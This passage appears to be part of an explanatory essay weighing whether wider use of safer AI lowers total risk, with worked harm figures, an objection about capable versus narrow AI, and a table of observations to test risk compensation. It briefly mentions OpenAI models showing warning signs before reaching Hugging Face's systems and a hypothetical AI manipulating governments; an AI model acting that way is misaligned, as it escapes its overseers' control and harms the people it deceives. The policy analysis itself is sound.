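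Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. That estimate is a year old, and the gap may have changed. The gap may also differ widely between skills, so a model that writes essays as well as the best models may still be much worse at hacking. Anthropic expected Mythos to have a head start of more than three months.

Openness might slow development if it went much further. In Gan's model, developers who publish every discovery immediately adopt the slow pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Real open-weight releases are much less open than this, because they arrive after a delay and developers keep much of their research private. The model also leaves out the help that publishing everything would give foreign rivals.

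### The case for using safer AI early

The strongest argument for promoting safer AI, even if total use grows, is that it could help society prepare for more dangerous systems. If those systems will arrive anyway, people would be better off having secure software, ready vaccines and competent regulators beforehand. AI that helps with these preparations could be worth using widely even if it adds some risk today.

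In the earlier example, doubling the use of AI after the shift led to 74 units of harm a year instead of the original 64, or 50 extra units over five years. Suppose a more dangerous generation of AI then arrives that would cause 500 units of harm in an unprepared world. If the extra use had lowered that to 400, it would have been worthwhile.

Defences can also last, because once a company repairs a software flaw, criminals can't exploit it in the repaired software, however capable their AI becomes. Companies have already used Mythos to find such flaws. In Gan's model, knowledge from safety research has a similarly lasting benefit, reducing the danger at every later stage. Doubling the productivity of that research lowers the model's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 44%, even though developers respond by racing as fast as they can.

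*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* from If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI capable enough to prevent a catastrophe would already be dangerous, while an AI narrow enough to be safe wouldn't stop another developer from causing one. For example, an AI that could persuade every government to ban dangerous development would need to understand and manipulate people extremely well. An AI that only wrote mathematical proofs would be much safer, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would prevent another developer from causing a catastrophe.

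This is a good objection to relying on one decisive invention. It is a weaker objection to relying on many modest improvements, since better-protected hospitals and power stations would limit the damage from some attacks even if not every dangerous developer were stopped. But Mythos supports part of the objection, because the skill that made it useful to defenders also made it too dangerous to sell to everyone.

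The case for early use is strongest for applications that help defenders more than attackers. A tool that repairs known flaws is a better candidate than one that finds new flaws and shows how to exploit them. The case also depends on timing. If defenders need two years to act on what AI finds and dangerous systems arrive after one, much of the benefit comes too late.

### Which observations would settle the question

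Researchers would need to measure more than the share of use that goes to safer AI.

| What to observe | If the safer mix is lowering risk | If other changes are cancelling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Total use of risky agents | It falls, or grows more slowly than it would have | It grows faster because safer products attracted users who later switched |
| Developers' response to a better safeguard | They leave the agent's permissions much as they were | They give it more freedom until incidents are as common as before |
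| Incidents during internal testing | They become rarer or less serious | They continue while public products improve |
| What developers do with extra revenue from safer products | They spend more of it on safety | They spend it on more dangerous systems |
| Time before rivals match a withheld capability | Defenders finish their most important repairs first | Attackers get the capability first |

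The response to better safeguards may be the easiest to test. A developer could give a new safeguard to a random half of its business customers, then record how much freedom both groups allowed their agents and how many harmful incidents they had over the next year. If the group with the safeguard let its agents do twice as much as the other group but had half as many incidents, the safeguard would have reduced total harm despite some risk compensation. If both groups had the same number of incidents, greater use would have cancelled the benefit. The test would show how customers respond, but not whether developers had started building something more dangerous.

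A few years without a catastrophe would prove little, so researchers would have to rely on near misses. OpenAI's models were showing warning signs weeks before they reached Hugging Face's systems. If developers had to report such signs to an independent body, it could check whether the signs became less frequent per test, and whether the number of tests grew faster than the risk per test fell.
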